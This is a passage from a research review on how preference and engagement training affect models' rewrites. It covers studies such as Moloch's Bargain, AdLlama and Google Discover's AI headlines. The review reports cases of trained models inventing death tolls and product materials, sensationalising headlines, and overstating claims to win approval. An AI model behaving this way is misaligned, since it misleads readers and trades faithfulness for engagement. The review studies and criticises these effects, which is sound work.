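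But relevance is a much looser standard than faithfulness. One article was about a fashion for bags and accessories decorated with weapons, drugs and body parts. The popularity-trained system's headline combined a question about "the worst offenders in the luggage" with the claim that designers "create naked women and abandoned babies into their ranges". A reader would surely call that headline relevant to the article. The popularity predictor also gave odd results for real headlines, classing only 25 per cent of the editors' headlines as attractive, compared with 35 per cent of the rival system's and 44 per cent of the popularity-trained system's.

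Both systems are far weaker than current language models, and their designers set out to produce eye-catching headlines. Their results show that training on a signal as crude as comment counts can make a model sensationalise, and that the effect depends heavily on what else the reward includes.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The title is their name for competitive success that a model achieves by behaving worse. They told the models to stay faithful. The prompt for the social media task, which is the closest to rewriting, asked for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

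The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, many of them from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each article, the model being trained wrote two posts. Each character read both and chose the one they would "like", giving reasons.

El and Zou used this feedback in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing post and trained the model to imitate the winner. In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each character thought of the two posts. They then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. After text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained Qwen's about 57.5 per cent of the time, and Llama's beat the untrained Llama's about 52.4 per cent.

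The researchers measured disinformation by asking GPT-4o whether each post contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the article. They repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town.

| Model and audience | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
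| Qwen, characters | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Llama, characters | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% (−12%) | 4.79% (+77%) |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% (−25%) | 5.66% (−3%) |

The abstract reports the largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent, which is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate fell after every kind of training, and even in the best-known Qwen result, Qwen invents numbers less often than the trained Llama. The paper also reports an average increase of 71 per cent for the character audience, calculated from the four relative changes. Averaging the rates instead gives a rise from 4.7 to 5.2 per cent, an increase of about 11 per cent. The 71 per cent figure is higher mostly because Qwen's rate started very low.

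The table also understates the role of chance. The audience can't have influenced the untrained models, yet Qwen's starting rate differs by a percentage point between the two experiments and Llama's by almost two. Qwen's increase after text feedback is larger than the difference between its starting rates and appears with both audiences, so it is probably real. The evidence for the other changes is weaker.

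The selection of winning posts could also have at most doubled the rate. If 1.66 per cent of Qwen's posts contain an invented number, only about 3.3 per cent of pairs include such a post. Even if the characters had always chosen it, a model that imitated the winners perfectly would have invented numbers in only about 3.3 per cent of its posts. Both trained versions exceeded that rate. This may be chance, or the training may have changed the posts more broadly, for example by encouraging the model to use more numbers of every kind, some of which would be wrong.

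The study's best-known example fits that explanation. The article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the post after rejection fine-tuning gave the correct one, and the post after text feedback gave 80. El and Zou call the last figure fabricated, and by the standard of faithfulness they are right. But a careless writer rounding 78 would also get 80, and one case can't show that the model had learned to exaggerate.

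The wording around the numbers is at least as relevant to embellishment. Where the untrained model wrote "a deadly explosion", the trained versions wrote "a devastating blast" and "another brutal bombing". The disinformation test doesn't count these changes because they involve no numbers. It would also miss a dropped hedge or an invented motive, but it would flag an invented number that made a story less dramatic. El and Zou therefore measured a kind of unfaithfulness that overlaps with embellishment, and may have missed most of the embellishment in the posts.

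Their check of the automatic grader used only 20 posts, half of them positive examples and half negative. Human annotators disagreed with the grader about one post in each half. That is respectable agreement, but the effect being measured is only three percentage points. If the grader were wrong about even one ordinary post in 20, its errors would outnumber the invented numbers that training added. Ten negative examples are too few to rule that out.

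The sales task produced a clearer example of embellishment. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about its material. After rejection fine-tuning the case was made from "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it was "soft and flexible silicone", a material the product description does not mention. Such misrepresentation remained rare, rising under text feedback from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent of Qwen's pitches and from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of Llama's. Populist language in campaign speeches was far more common and rose more consistently, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. On average, misrepresentation and populist language also rose with the second audience, but invented election statistics did not.

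El and Zou's audience was simulated, which is an obvious weakness, but they also tested one task on people. Participants chose the trained Llama's product description over the untrained one in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, close to the simulated result. So the training also made the model's writing more appealing to real people, at least for shopping. It is harder to assume the same for news, because real readers may know the facts or see other reports. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

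The simulated readers also never saw the article, which makes it hard to attribute the result to engagement rather than approval. A conscientious rater who had only the two posts couldn't have known that the death toll was 78 either. The study changed both the question, from "which is better?" to "which would you like?", and what information the reader had. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers would have to train one model on each question, with the article visible to half of the readers in each case.

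### News and advertising

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025), a study of rewriting longer news texts, found few factual errors but a lot of dramatisation. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a more engaging and a less engaging version of each of 13,508 widely shared New York Times articles. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to imitate the more engaging versions and used DPO to train it to produce those rather than the less engaging ones. They trained a second model to write engagingly while avoiding politically divisive wording, which they call polarisation.

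Another language model, Gemini, compared the results with the originals on ten-point scales.

| Training goal | Change in engagement | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Engagement and less polarisation | +2.13 | +0.80 |

The second model kept most of the gain in engagement with less than half the increase in polarisation. In one article from the pandemic, Congress's doctor tells officials that his office can't test all 100 senators for the coronavirus. In the original, some people took this as a warning. The model trained only for engagement called it a "startling revelation" and a "chilling message". The model trained for both goals called it "sobering", which is milder but still more dramatic than the original.

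The reporter had paraphrased a historian's opinion that the president was hurting his own credibility with voters. The engagement-only version also put a close variant of that paraphrase in quotation marks, as the historian's own words. A reader would probably not notice, since the opinion is the same, but a newspaper would have to print a correction.

When Cheng and colleagues reviewed 983 generated articles by hand, they found signs of hallucination in only 3 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that training for engagement necessarily fills a text with invented facts. It is much weaker evidence about embellishment, because a reviewer looking for factual errors could easily accept a phrase like "chilling message". We also can't compare the 3 per cent with El and Zou's figures, which count only invented numbers in short posts.

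The study supports the engagement view less directly than its title suggests. Its engagement scores came from GPT-4o-mini, not from readers' clicks, and correlated at 0.65 with people's ratings, so in this report's terms the reward was closer to a rater's judgement than to an engagement signal. The instructions also asked for more engaging articles. The study does show that engaging prose need not be provocative. In the original articles, a strong opening and a clear narrative predicted engagement best, while provocative language was strongly associated with polarisation (0.68) and only weakly with engagement (0.24).

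Meta has trained a model on actual clicks. Its advertising software offers businesses alternative versions of their ad text, and in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe AdLlama, a model trained to write them. They collected about 7 million pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, and marked the text with the higher click rate as preferred. They then trained the model with standard RLHF, adding a length penalty because it tended to write too much.

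Click data of this kind can turn a slight preference into a strong reward, because each pair records which text did better but not by how much. Suppose two texts differ only in one negative word, and readers click on the more negative one 158 times per 10,000 views and the other 154 times, the rates found at Upworthy. After 2,000 views each, the more negative text would lead only about 54 per cent of the time. After a million views each, it would lead about 98 per cent of the time, and a reward model that learned this pattern would score it nearly four points higher. In practice, Meta's reward model predicted the better text only 57 per cent of the time, so it missed most of what drives clicks on an advertisement.

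Even so, the training raised click rates in a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers. Those with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for those with the model it was trained from, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent. They also created more ad variations, about 20 each instead of 17.

This is almost the before-and-after comparison needed to establish cause, with real readers and a real rewriting task. But the trial measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements, not whether the new text claimed more than the advertiser's own. Jiang and colleagues report that too much training led to irrelevant or repetitive text, which they avoided by stopping early, but they don't report exaggeration. An advertiser also has to select each variation before it runs, and knows the product well enough to reject a false claim, though not every advertiser will want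 to reject a flattering one. Comparing the claims in a sample of each model's suggestions with those in the original text would take little work and answer the question directly.

### Google's AI headlines

In December 2025 The Verge reported that Google Discover, the feed of stories in Google's phone app, was replacing some publishers' headlines with very short ones written by AI. An Ars Technica article about the likely price of Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, appeared as "Steam Machine price revealed", though Valve had not revealed a price. An article about sales at a single German retailer became "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". An article about a trick with child characters in the game *Baldur's Gate 3* became "BG3 players exploit children".

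All three headlines embellish. One presents an expectation as an announcement, another turns one shop's sales into a general victory, and the last makes a joke about a game sound like a crime. Google first called the headlines a small experiment. In January 2026, it told The Verge that they were part of a feature that performed well for user satisfaction, and that each headline described a topic covered by several sites and wasn't a rewrite of one article's headline.

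We would expect that defence if the engagement view were right, since readers can be satisfied with a headline they have no reason to doubt. But Google hasn't published how it trained the model or how it measures satisfaction, which could be through surveys, clicks or time spent in the feed. Engagement may also have played no part in training and mattered only later, when Google decided whether to keep the feature.

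Compression may explain the errors just as well. The headlines are about four words long, and a writer who cuts "at one German retailer" to save space widens the claim without meaning to. Some of the AI headlines were also duller than the originals. The Verge's "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" became "Microsoft developers using AI", a change unlikely to attract clicks. Compression explains "Steam Machine price revealed" less well, because "revealed" adds an event that hadn't happened. A fair test would count how many headlines overstate their articles and how many understate them, then compare those counts with the counts for equally short headlines from a model that had no engagement training. The existing examples can't support that comparison because there are only a handful, and they were chosen by journalists who were annoyed by them.

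Google has since given AI-written text a larger role in Discover. In June 2026, Tobitt reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (2026) that the feed appeared to be grouping publishers' related stories under a prominent AI summary. In October, Southern described in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (2026) job listings for teams that would generate and recommend AI content for the feed. Google has also tested a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview of a topic instead of the publisher's page. Sharma points out in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (2026) that fewer people may then open the original articles, where they would learn that a headline had oversold the story.

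## The case that preference training makes rewrites plainer

Preference training could also make a model's prose less dramatic, if charged wording loses more approval than it gains. Some raters will like "a shocking failure" and others will object to it, but almost nobody objects to "a failure". Raters who follow developers' safety rules also mark down insults and inflammatory claims, so a model may learn to avoid strong language in general, even when the source contains it.

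### The argument from safe wording

Preference training could make rewrites plainer even without a majority of raters disliking charged language. Suppose, for illustration, that half the raters mildly like a charged phrase and choose the version containing it 62 per cent of the time, while the other half strongly dislike it and choose that version 12 per cent of the time. The charged version then wins 37 per cent of comparisons, which is a disadvantage of about half a point in the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example, a disadvantage of that size was enough to make embellishment rare.

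In a slightly different version of the argument, Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that emotional words make the reward less predictable, and that training therefore favours "low-risk" ones. But the standard objective maximises the average reward, so disagreement among raters does not by itself count against a word. If half the raters liked a word and half disliked it, training would discourage it only if the dislike were stronger than the liking.

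The tone that preference training rewards depends on who the raters are. Movva and colleagues compared seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?* and found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the annotators behind two other datasets tend to reject them. Users of LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, often vote for toxic content over a refusal. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that general arena votes don't favour polite answers, although votes in two other datasets do. Raters may also pay little attention to tone. Developers told the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) to judge substance, and only 5.9 per cent of the reasons they gave for their choices mentioned style. That figure is a rough guide, since tone can sway people who don't mention it.

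At least one finished model tones down offensive language when a user asks only for a paraphrase. For *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times. Linguists then labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. Only 16 per cent of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 52 per cent had become informal. In one paraphrase, the model replaced a homophobic slur with "individual".

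Of the polite sentences, 87 per cent stayed polite. The others were rated more offensive, but polite is the lowest level on the scale, so any change had to be upward, and some of the changes probably reflect disagreement between annotators. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the cleaning-up to alignment training, but this is an inference, because they tested only the finished model. A rewrite can also be dramatic without being offensive. A model could remove every slur and still change "a modest improvement" to "a remarkable improvement".

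### Summaries before and after training

Krasitskii and colleagues compared summarisation models before and after preference training. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then applied preference training at several values of $\beta$, using either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF).

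A separate classifier scored the sentiment of the summaries. The main measure was sentiment variance, or how widely those scores spread across the dataset. Low variance means the summaries cluster around one emotional level, which the paper takes to be neutral.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
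| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The paper summarises these results as a fall of 30 to 40 per cent under PPO and 25 to 30 per cent under DPO. Those ranges are close to the average for each method, but the results vary more widely with $\beta$ than the ranges suggest.

The calmer summaries were also less faithful to the tone of their sources by the paper's measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence between the sentiment of the sources and that of the summaries rose from 0.082 for the reference model to 0.145 after standard RLHF, so preference training wasn't simply correcting exaggeration by the reference model.

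Three annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries. On a scale where lower means more neutral, they gave the reference model's summaries an average of 3.4 and the RLHF summaries 2.1. This check is small but important, because variance would also fall to zero if every summary became equally alarming, so it can't establish neutrality alone.

### Does the KL penalty remove the emotion?

Krasitskii and colleagues split the training updates into the parts that came from the reward, the KL penalty and clipping (PPO's limit on the size of each update), and estimated how each part affected emotional words. They attribute about 82 per cent of the push against those words to the KL penalty.

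Their table shows that 82 per cent of the penalty's own effect was negative, not that the penalty caused 82 per cent of the suppression. It divides each component's effect into a positive and a negative share: 18 and 82 per cent for the penalty, 42 and 58 for the reward, and 25 and 75 for clipping. If the three components had equal total effects, the penalty would account for only 38 per cent of the suppression. The table doesn't give those totals, so we can't calculate the penalty's actual share.

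The explanation also conflicts with how the penalty works. If training has made an emotional word less likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty pushes its probability back up. The penalty can stop a model from becoming more emotional than its reference model, but it shouldn't make the model less emotional.

As $\beta$ grows, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the optimal model approaches one, so the variance should move back towards the reference model's 0.210. Yet the reported variance falls from 0.184 to 0.121 and then to 0.073 as $\beta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The DPO results show the same unexpected trend. Both sets of figures would fit the theory well in reverse order, which might suggest a labelling error, but the paper's argument relies on the order as printed.

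Variance could, in principle, fall and then recover as $\beta$ grows if the reward were higher for neutral summaries than for most emotional ones, but highest for a rare, very emotional kind. Even then, the reward would be removing the emotion and the penalty would be limiting that removal.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and unexpectedly found that a larger $\beta$ made its summaries of a given post less varied. In *SuperHF* (2023), which used a different training method, a model trained without the penalty ended up giving near-identical answers, while one trained with a substantial penalty stayed about as varied as its base model. Variety of wording isn't the same as emotional range, but Kirk and Mediratta's result shows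 that training can depart from the theory.

The software may also have changed $\beta$ during training. Krasitskii and colleagues used the TRL library, and according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, older versions of TRL included a controller that adjusted $\beta$ to keep the divergence near a target. With such a controller, the stated $\beta$ would be only a starting value, which could make the differences between settings less clear but would be very unlikely to reverse them.

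### The companion paper and the proposed remedy

Two months earlier, the same group had published a companion paper with a similar design, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), which attributes 62 per cent of the suppression to the KL penalty, 28 per cent to the reward and 10 per cent to clipping. Unlike the 82 per cent figure, these add up to a whole. But another table in the June paper shows the reward raising the probability of emotional words slightly more than that of neutral words. If that table is right, the reward model didn't penalise charged language at all, which undermines the safe-wording argument.

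The two papers also differ on languages. The August paper claims that Finnish and Hungarian summaries lost more emotion than English ones, but it reports higher variance after training for Finnish (0.163) and Hungarian (0.175) than for English (0.121), and higher variance means less flattening. The claim could still be true if the reference model's variance differed between languages, but its variance for Hungarian would have to have been above 0.30, and the paper doesn't give a separate baseline for each language.

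The June paper does give a baseline for each language, and its figures fit the claim better. Variance fell from 0.72 to 0.54 in English (25 per cent) and from 0.64 to 0.40 in Hungarian (38 per cent). But these figures compare summaries with their source texts, not with the reference model's summaries, so they include any emotion lost through shortening. The researchers also produced the non-English texts by machine translation, which can change the tone.

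The companion paper can't serve as an independent replication either. It reports the variance after RLHF as between 0.44 and 0.58 in one table, but as 0.121 in two others, the same figure as in August. These values can't all describe the same measurement.

Both papers propose the same remedy, which is to relax the penalty on emotional words. For each word $t$, they replace $\beta$ with

$$\beta\,\bigl(1-\gamma\,s(t)\bigr),$$

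where $s(t)$ is 1 for an emotional word and 0 for any other, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the discount. With $\gamma=0.3$, the variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158, and with $\gamma=0.5$ it rose to 0.167. That is 42 and 52 per cent of the variance lost in training. The papers report smaller improvements of 18 and 22 per cent, without making clear how they calculated them. In the August paper, the annotators' average also recovered, from 2.1 to 2.9.

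It is unclear why this worked. If the reward disfavoured emotional words, a weaker tie to the reference model should have let training remove more of them. If the reward favoured them, ordinary RLHF shouldn't have made the summaries less emotional than the reference model's. The weaker tie may simply have made emotional words easier to overuse, adding emotion regardless of what had removed it.

The remedy could also cause embellishment, because it reduces the penalty for every emotional word, whether or not the source contains anything similar. A model trained this way might keep the anger in an angry Reddit post, but it would also be penalized less for calling the modest improvement in the Leeds study "remarkable".

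### What survives

These problems weaken the explanation more than the main comparison. Variance was below the reference model's at all six settings and under both training methods, and the human annotators noticed the difference. This is some evidence that preference training can flatten summaries of emotional texts, but the inconsistencies leave the size of the effect very uncertain. Besides those involving the languages and the penalty, there is another in the August paper, which states that summaries in fresh wording lost the most emotion, although its table gives them the highest variance of the three types it compares.

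Raters who wanted only the facts might have caused the emotional flattening without objecting to emotion. In OpenAI's summarisation project, preference training improved coverage more than it improved any other quality, and a summary that gives more of its limited space to facts has less room for feelings. Some of OpenAI's earlier summarisers had avoided embellishment by copying whole sentences from the source.

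The choice of sources also limits the result. Both papers kept only texts with clearly positive or negative sentiment, so that any loss of sentiment would be measurable. A summary of an angry post can become calmer than the original much more easily than it can become angrier. The filter would probably have removed a sober report on 240 office workers, the kind of text that leaves the most room for embellishment.

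### More formal, with more emotional words

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026), a study of newer models, shows why "plainer" needs a careful definition. It used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, Reddit and other sources. Three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewrote each story under three instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. The instructions were to improve the story, just to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice.

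Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. The effect size $d$ is the average change divided by a standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. These are some of the changes when the models were told to improve the story, averaged over the three models:

| Feature | Change | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% | −1.13 |
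| Average word length | +9% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Emotional words | +14% | +0.58 |

Each of the 13 features moved in the same direction in all three models. The average effect, ignoring direction, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Asking only for a rewrite barely changed the overall average, from 1.11 to 1.16. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced it to 0.76.

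The rewrites became more formal but also had a higher share of emotional words. Part of that increase may come from the loss of function words. If these make up about half of a story, replacing 8 per cent of them with other words would raise the share of every kind of content word by about 8 per cent. That would leave an increase of roughly 6 per cent in emotional words unexplained. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) also found that model edits made essays' language more emotional, even though heavy model use made their positions more neutral.

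Formal wording can exaggerate. In one oral history, an insurance executive says of the profession that "you really develop some unique skills". Asked only to rewrite the story, Gemini wrote that the profession's "rigorous demands" naturally give a person "a highly specialized and unique skill set". The rewrite is more formal than the original and makes a bigger claim. It would look more restrained if judged by a count of contractions, and its sentiment score might barely differ from the original's. In another story, Claude was told to preserve the author's voice but added the line "Something inside me shifted" to an account of messaging a stranger.

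None of this shows what preference training did. Van Nuenen compared finished models' rewrites with the human originals, and notes that this design can't separate the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning, alignment and default settings. A reference model might have made the same stories at least as formal.

### What the view predicts

If training rewards safe wording, a preference-trained model should remove charged language from a dramatic source and leave a plain source plain. It should also replace "modest" with "remarkable" less often than its reference model does. If it did so more often, that would be evidence against this view.

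The view applies much less to how certain a rewrite sounds. "Brings a modest improvement" is no more emotional or offensive than "may bring a modest improvement", so a preference for inoffensive wording does not lead a model to keep the "may".

Preference training might instead pull every text towards a similar tone, which would affect plain sources differently. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four open models to polish messages while keeping their meaning, and used other models to judge how the results would read. Llama-3.1-8B removed profanity from 82 per cent of the messages that contained it and intensifiers such as "very" from 65 per cent. In one comment, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

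After polishing, the most hostile fifth of messages read as 1.88 standard deviations less hostile, while the least hostile fifth changed by only 0.16. Translating the messages into German and back preserved most of the hostility, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. But the polished messages read as more distressed than the originals at every level of distress, and the increase was larger for the calmest writers (0.61 standard deviations) than for the most distressed (0.27).

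These were again finished models, and no human readers judged the polished messages. But if preference training does pull texts towards a common tone, an angry post about the Leeds study would lose much of its anger, while the study's own sober sentence might become slightly more dramatic.

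## The case that models inherit exaggeration from human writing

A language model might exaggerate because the people who wrote its training text did, rather than because of preference training. The internet text a model first learns from includes research papers, but also press releases, news stories and social media posts that retell the research, often in bolder terms. People also tend to drop a claim's qualifications when they shorten it, and a model that learned from their summaries might do the same.

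In the earlier worked example, the reference model embellished 10 per cent of its rewrites before preference training changed that rate. Most people would accept that human writing explains much of the initial rate. The disputed claim is that preference training leaves it roughly unchanged.

### Exaggeration in science news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities. They compared each release with the paper behind it and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. A release or story counted as exaggerated only if it went beyond the paper's own claims. They rated causal claims drawn from correlations on a seven-step scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well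 below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger health advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, which universities rarely issue without the scientists' approval. When a release on correlational research got any coverage, it led to nearly three stories on average. A model's training text may therefore contain several exaggerated retellings of a result for every careful original.

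Exaggeration didn't clearly help press releases get covered. Newspapers picked up 57 per cent of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. That suggests people don't need a reliable reward from an audience to keep exaggerating, although press officers may believe there is one.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the exercise with 534 releases from journals such as The Lancet and Nature. The rates of exaggeration were lower, at 23 per cent for advice and 21 per cent for causal claims. Across both sets of releases, only 14 per cent included caveats about causal claims. When a release included such a caveat, 46 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 10 per cent when it didn't.

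Other studies found less consistent exaggeration. *Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases on genetics and health with 71 news stories and found no clear trend towards more deterministic claims in the news. The releases already left out qualifications and used phrases such as "fat gene".

Wührl and colleagues skipped the press release and compared papers directly with news stories and tweets, in about 800 pairs of findings.

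| Change from the paper | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 33% | 33% |
| Stronger causal claim | 14% | 12% |
| Broader | 43% | 67% |
| Narrower | 29% | 17% |
| Markedly more sensational | 40% | 51% |

Certainty changed in 60 per cent of all pairs. The retelling stated the finding with more certainty in a third of pairs and with less in about 27 per cent. Human retellings therefore lean only slightly towards raising certainty, and more strongly towards widening scope. The rates are less reliable than the direction. Wührl and colleagues left out pairs in which the retelling was almost identical to the paper, which raises every figure. Their annotators also often disagreed, which adds false changes in both directions.

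### Charged headlines

News headlines are another possible source of exaggeration. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) sorted 63,926 Chinese headlines from three outlets into five levels. The lowest was objective description, the fourth was suspense or threat, and the fifth combined several kinds of manipulation. The top two levels made up 6.8 per cent of headlines at Xinhua, the state news agency, 10.1 per cent at China News Service and 17.2 per cent at Jingchu Net. By subject, health had the highest share, 25.2 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for finance.

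Milder devices were much more common. Only 36.1 per cent of the headlines had no identifiable device, and 20.7 per cent used a shocking number. A shocking number may be accurate, though, and the audit didn't compare the headlines with their articles, so it measures how charged headlines are rather than how often they embellish. The headlines also date from January to September 2026, too late for most of the models in the studies described here to have been trained on them, so they are at best a sample of the kind of text those models learned from.

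### Writing in the style of news

A model that has learned from many genres must work out from the prompt which one to continue. We can describe this roughly as a weighted average:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_g P(g\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,g)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a rewrite and $g$ is a genre. Suppose, with made-up figures, that writers of research prose drop a hedge 5 per cent of the time and journalists drop it 40 per cent of the time. If a plain request for a paraphrase gives news a weight of 20 per cent and research prose 80 per cent, the model drops the hedge in 12 per cent of its rewrites. If adding "as a news story" raises the weight of news to 95 per cent, the figure rises to 38 per cent. A user who asks only for a change of style would therefore often get a more certain claim as well.

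The change happens word by word. A model asked to rewrite the invented Leeds study as news is likely to open with "Researchers have", because many science stories do. A strong verb such as "discovered" is then likely to follow. After "discovered that", a flat statement is more likely than a hedged one, because people seldom write that someone discovered something may be true. The result is "Researchers have discovered that a short afternoon walk improves sleep."

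Belem and colleagues saw this pattern when they asked models to rewrite sentences from research papers as a New York Times journalist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised or lowered the expressed certainty in 75 per cent of its news versions, compared with 48 per cent of its paraphrases. The news versions used phrases such as "Researchers have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the papers' "We find", and its rate was only slightly higher for news versions (44 per cent) than for paraphrases (38 per cent).

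Genre could also explain why the models changed certainty less often in radiology reports, which have established conventions for expressing degrees of doubt. But a radiology report also describes a single patient the model has learned nothing about. Belem and colleagues suggest that this may also make the model less likely to substitute familiar, more confident phrasing.

### Shortening

A length limit can have a similar effect in any genre. The Leeds sentence has 21 words:

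> A study of 240 office workers in Leeds found that a short afternoon walk may bring a modest improvement in sleep.

A headline writer has to mention the walk and the sleep, because they are the subject. The writer can cut the first ten words, which give the sample and the place, and still have a complete sentence. Shortening "may bring a modest improvement in sleep" to "improves sleep" saves five more words but removes the hedge and the size of the effect. After a little more trimming, the headline is "Afternoon walks improve sleep". The cuts alone have made the claim broader and more certain, and made the effect seem larger.

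People drop the same details when they have more room. *Press releases by academic medical centers* (Woloshin, Schwartz and Casella, 2009) reports that 23 per cent of releases about original research on people omitted the size of the study and 34 per cent gave no figures for the results. Sumner and colleagues (2016) suggest that some exaggeration is an unintended result of writing simpler, more direct sentences with fewer words.

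But a length limit seldom forces a writer to drop the hedge. "Afternoon walks may improve sleep" is only one word longer than "Afternoon walks improve sleep." Describing the sample takes many more words, so a length limit should lead writers to broaden findings more than to raise certainty. The annotated tweets fit this prediction: they broadened findings far more often than news stories did, but raised certainty no more often. In a larger sample that Wührl and colleagues labelled automatically, however, tweets also raised certainty more often.

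Shortening also can't explain embellishments that add words, such as the office workers' sleepless years, and there is no obvious reason it would change "modest" to "remarkable". It may even make a dramatic source less dramatic, because "devastating" is as easy to cut as "modest".

Belem and colleagues tested how much of the increase in certainty was due to length. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources, but asking for a news version still increased certainty after they controlled for length and similarity of meaning. Several models also raised certainty in about 45 to 55 per cent of the news versions that were within one word of the source's length, so shortening is not the only cause.

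### A figure of speech from advertising

Models may also have picked up dramatic habits from advertising. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies phrasing like "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting what one has just said, here by replacing a plain description with a grander one. Cicero used it against the conspirator Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." A paraphrase of the Leeds study would embellish in the same way if it called the walk "not a break, but a path to better sleep."

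In an essay, Boggia traces models' exaggeration partly to the advertising copy, motivational posts and sales pages in their training text, but calls this source "a plausible pressure rather than a measured one". Boggia gives more weight to RLHF, calling it "probably the decisive" source and arguing that raters like answers that sound confident. Boggia also cites Juzek and Ward, who found no evidence that the raw training data was responsible for models' overuse of words such as "delve".

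Boggia had three Claude models write short texts in several genres and compared how often they and human writers used the figure. In journalism, the models used it about as often as people did (2.0 times per 10,000 words against 2.4). In speeches they used it about twice as often (33.5 against 14.9), and in informal answers to questions much less often (1.3 against 8.2). Neither of the last two differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres, and the human speeches were by presidents such as Lincoln and Jefferson, whose style is dated.

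In promotional writing, the models used the rhetorical figure 26.4 times per 10,000 words, but Boggia had no human promotional texts for comparison. The study therefore can't show whether models use it as often as the writing they supposedly learned it from. It also didn't include any base models. The preference for "not only X but Y" that Zamaraeva and colleagues found gives some support to Boggia's emphasis on RLHF, since it is one of the forms Boggia counted.

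### Testing the view

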